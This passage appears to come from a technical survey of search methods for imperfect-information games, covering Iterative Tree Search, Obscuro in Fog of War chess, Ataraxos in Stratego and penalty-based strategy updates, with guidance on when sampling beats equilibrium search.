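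Iterative Tree Search corrects two weaknesses of HyperPlay-II, the program that assigned value to information in ExplodingBomb. In an extended version of that game, a teammate can reveal the right wire at once, which deducts 20 points, or a turn later, which deducts 10. Waiting is better because it leads to a score of 90 instead of 80. HyperPlay-II scores revealing the wire at once as 75 and waiting as 70, because it assumes that the teammate may not reveal it on the next turn. Iterative Tree Search learns to wait within 200 iterations.

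In BankerAndThief, HyperPlay-II's split of $40 and $60 works only against a greedy thief. Even if the banker randomises which bank gets the smaller amount, that split guarantees only $24 on average, while an even split guarantees $25. In a version with four banks, after a million iterations, Iterative Tree Search put $50 in its own bank and $50 in one other 94% of the time.

It also solves Frank and Basin's example of non-locality, the three-world tree where Max should take 100 at *D*. It chose that move 99% of the time after fewer than 100 iterations. But each iteration visits every position in the game, and Chitizadeh and Thielscher report that the method performed poorly in larger games such as poker.

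### Fog of War chess

Poker suits belief-based methods because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, so a player may have to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion.

The bigger problem is that players may have to reason about each other's knowledge. The opponent may think some positions are possible that the player has ruled out. The player may then have to consider what the opponent thinks the player believes in those positions, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that the set of positions connected this way can reach $10^{18}$, while in two-player hold'em it never exceeds about 1.6 million.

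Their program, Obscuro, cuts the chain short. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, and on each turn it does the following:

1. It samples a few hundred positions from the list and adds them to the tree from its previous search.
2. It removes a position from the tree if it knows that the opponent knows that it knows the position is impossible.
3. It computes an approximate equilibrium of the tree with a fast version of CFR, using limits of the kind that Resolving introduced.
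4. It adds new moves to the tree where the players are likely to go, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.
5. It chooses at random among at most three of the best moves.

The search tree can still contain positions that Obscuro has ruled out but the opponent hasn't. This lets Obscuro bluff, which PIMC and basic ISMCTS can't do.

Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro won 16 games and lost 4 against the world's top-ranked player. It also won 97 of 100 games against other human players and scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program. When Zhang and Sandholm let it choose among more than three moves, or randomise when its search had not classed that as safe, the normal version scored 70.2% against the altered one. In theory, equilibrium play involves randomising, but an approximate solution also gives some probability to bad moves.

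This strength comes without a guarantee, because the positions that Obscuro removes could matter to the decision. Obscuro also evaluates positions at the edge of its tree with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players can see the whole board. Strategy fusion is therefore absent inside the tree but can return beyond it, as in Extended PIMC. Zhang and Sandholm suggest learning an evaluation designed for hidden information instead.

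### Stratego and a small step from a good strategy

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so a program cannot list even the positions consistent with what one player has seen. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, returned to sampling for their program, Ataraxos, but combined it with a strategy learned from self-play.

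Ataraxos has one neural network that learns to choose moves and predict results, and another that learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples arrangements of those pieces from the second network. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, lets the first network play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results. The simulated players choose without seeing the hidden pieces, so the method resembles Furtak's imperfect information Monte Carlo more than PIMC.

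Simply playing the move with the best average would make the program predictable and would bring back the problem of fixed beliefs. Ataraxos instead shifts its learned strategy a limited distance towards the better moves. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, describe a simple form of this update, which chooses the strategy that maximises the average result minus a penalty for moving away from the original. The solution is

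$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{q(a)/\eta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original strategy, $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and a larger $\eta$ means a smaller change.

In Coin Toss, suppose the guesser starts with the correct strategy but wrongly believes that heads has a 60% chance. Guessing heads then seems to be worth 0.2 and guessing tails −0.2. Always guessing heads would let the owner average $0.75. With $\eta = 1$, the update raises the probability of guessing heads only from 25% to about 33%, so the owner can average only about $0.08. Such small updates would also slow the correction of a bad starting strategy, so the method relies on good training.

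Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos did not adapt. The main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. An earlier industrial project had spent millions without matching the top players.

In August 2026, Kubicek and colleagues showed how to give the opponent the imaginary option of taking a fixed payoff instead of entering the subgame, in games of this size. Earlier programs had to build the whole subgame to add this option. The new program instead trains a small temporary network to decide when the opponent would enter and when they would take the payoff, so it can learn from sampled games. In Battleship, a player that trained further during the game won more than 80% of games against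 one that didn't.

They also prove a limit on the damage from the penalty method. If the original strategies have exploitability $\epsilon$ and no payoff is larger than 1, solving the whole game with the penalty gives an exploitability of at most

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, this is 0.21, so the limit allows play to become much worse than the original. The limit can also fail when the program applies the method to a subgame rather than the whole game.

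### What these methods cost, and when to sample

The size of the belief state rules out ReBeL's approach in many card games. In bridge, a public belief state has to include the defenders' possible hands and every hand that declarer might hold from the defenders' point of view. With dummy and the first lead on the table, declarer could hold about 5.4 billion hands before considering the auction, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* gives the same reason for sampling instead of equilibrium search in Legends of Code and Magic.

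The guarantees also require two players with opposite interests. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays both seats equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With three players, as in skat, the other two may hurt the first even if each follows some equilibrium, and equilibria are harder to compute.

Bridge has two sides, but each defender sees only one of the defending hands. If a program treated the defenders as one player, that player would have to forget one hand whenever it played from the other. CFR's guarantee assumes that players never forget what they have seen.

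Programs can still play well without these guarantees. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to beat the best earlier programs in Hanabi, where all players cooperate, and in the full three-player version of Dou Di Zhu, where two players are partners. They didn't test bridge, and their method needs a fast simulator and millions of practice games.

PIMC needs no training and remains a practical choice for trick-taking games with partners or several players, especially when each card played reveals a lot and opponents have little chance to study the program. If there is time for more computation, αμ or a level of recursion can correct some of PIMC's errors. Equilibrium search is the better choice in two-player poker, because a strong opponent can exploit predictable play and the belief states are small enough to handle.
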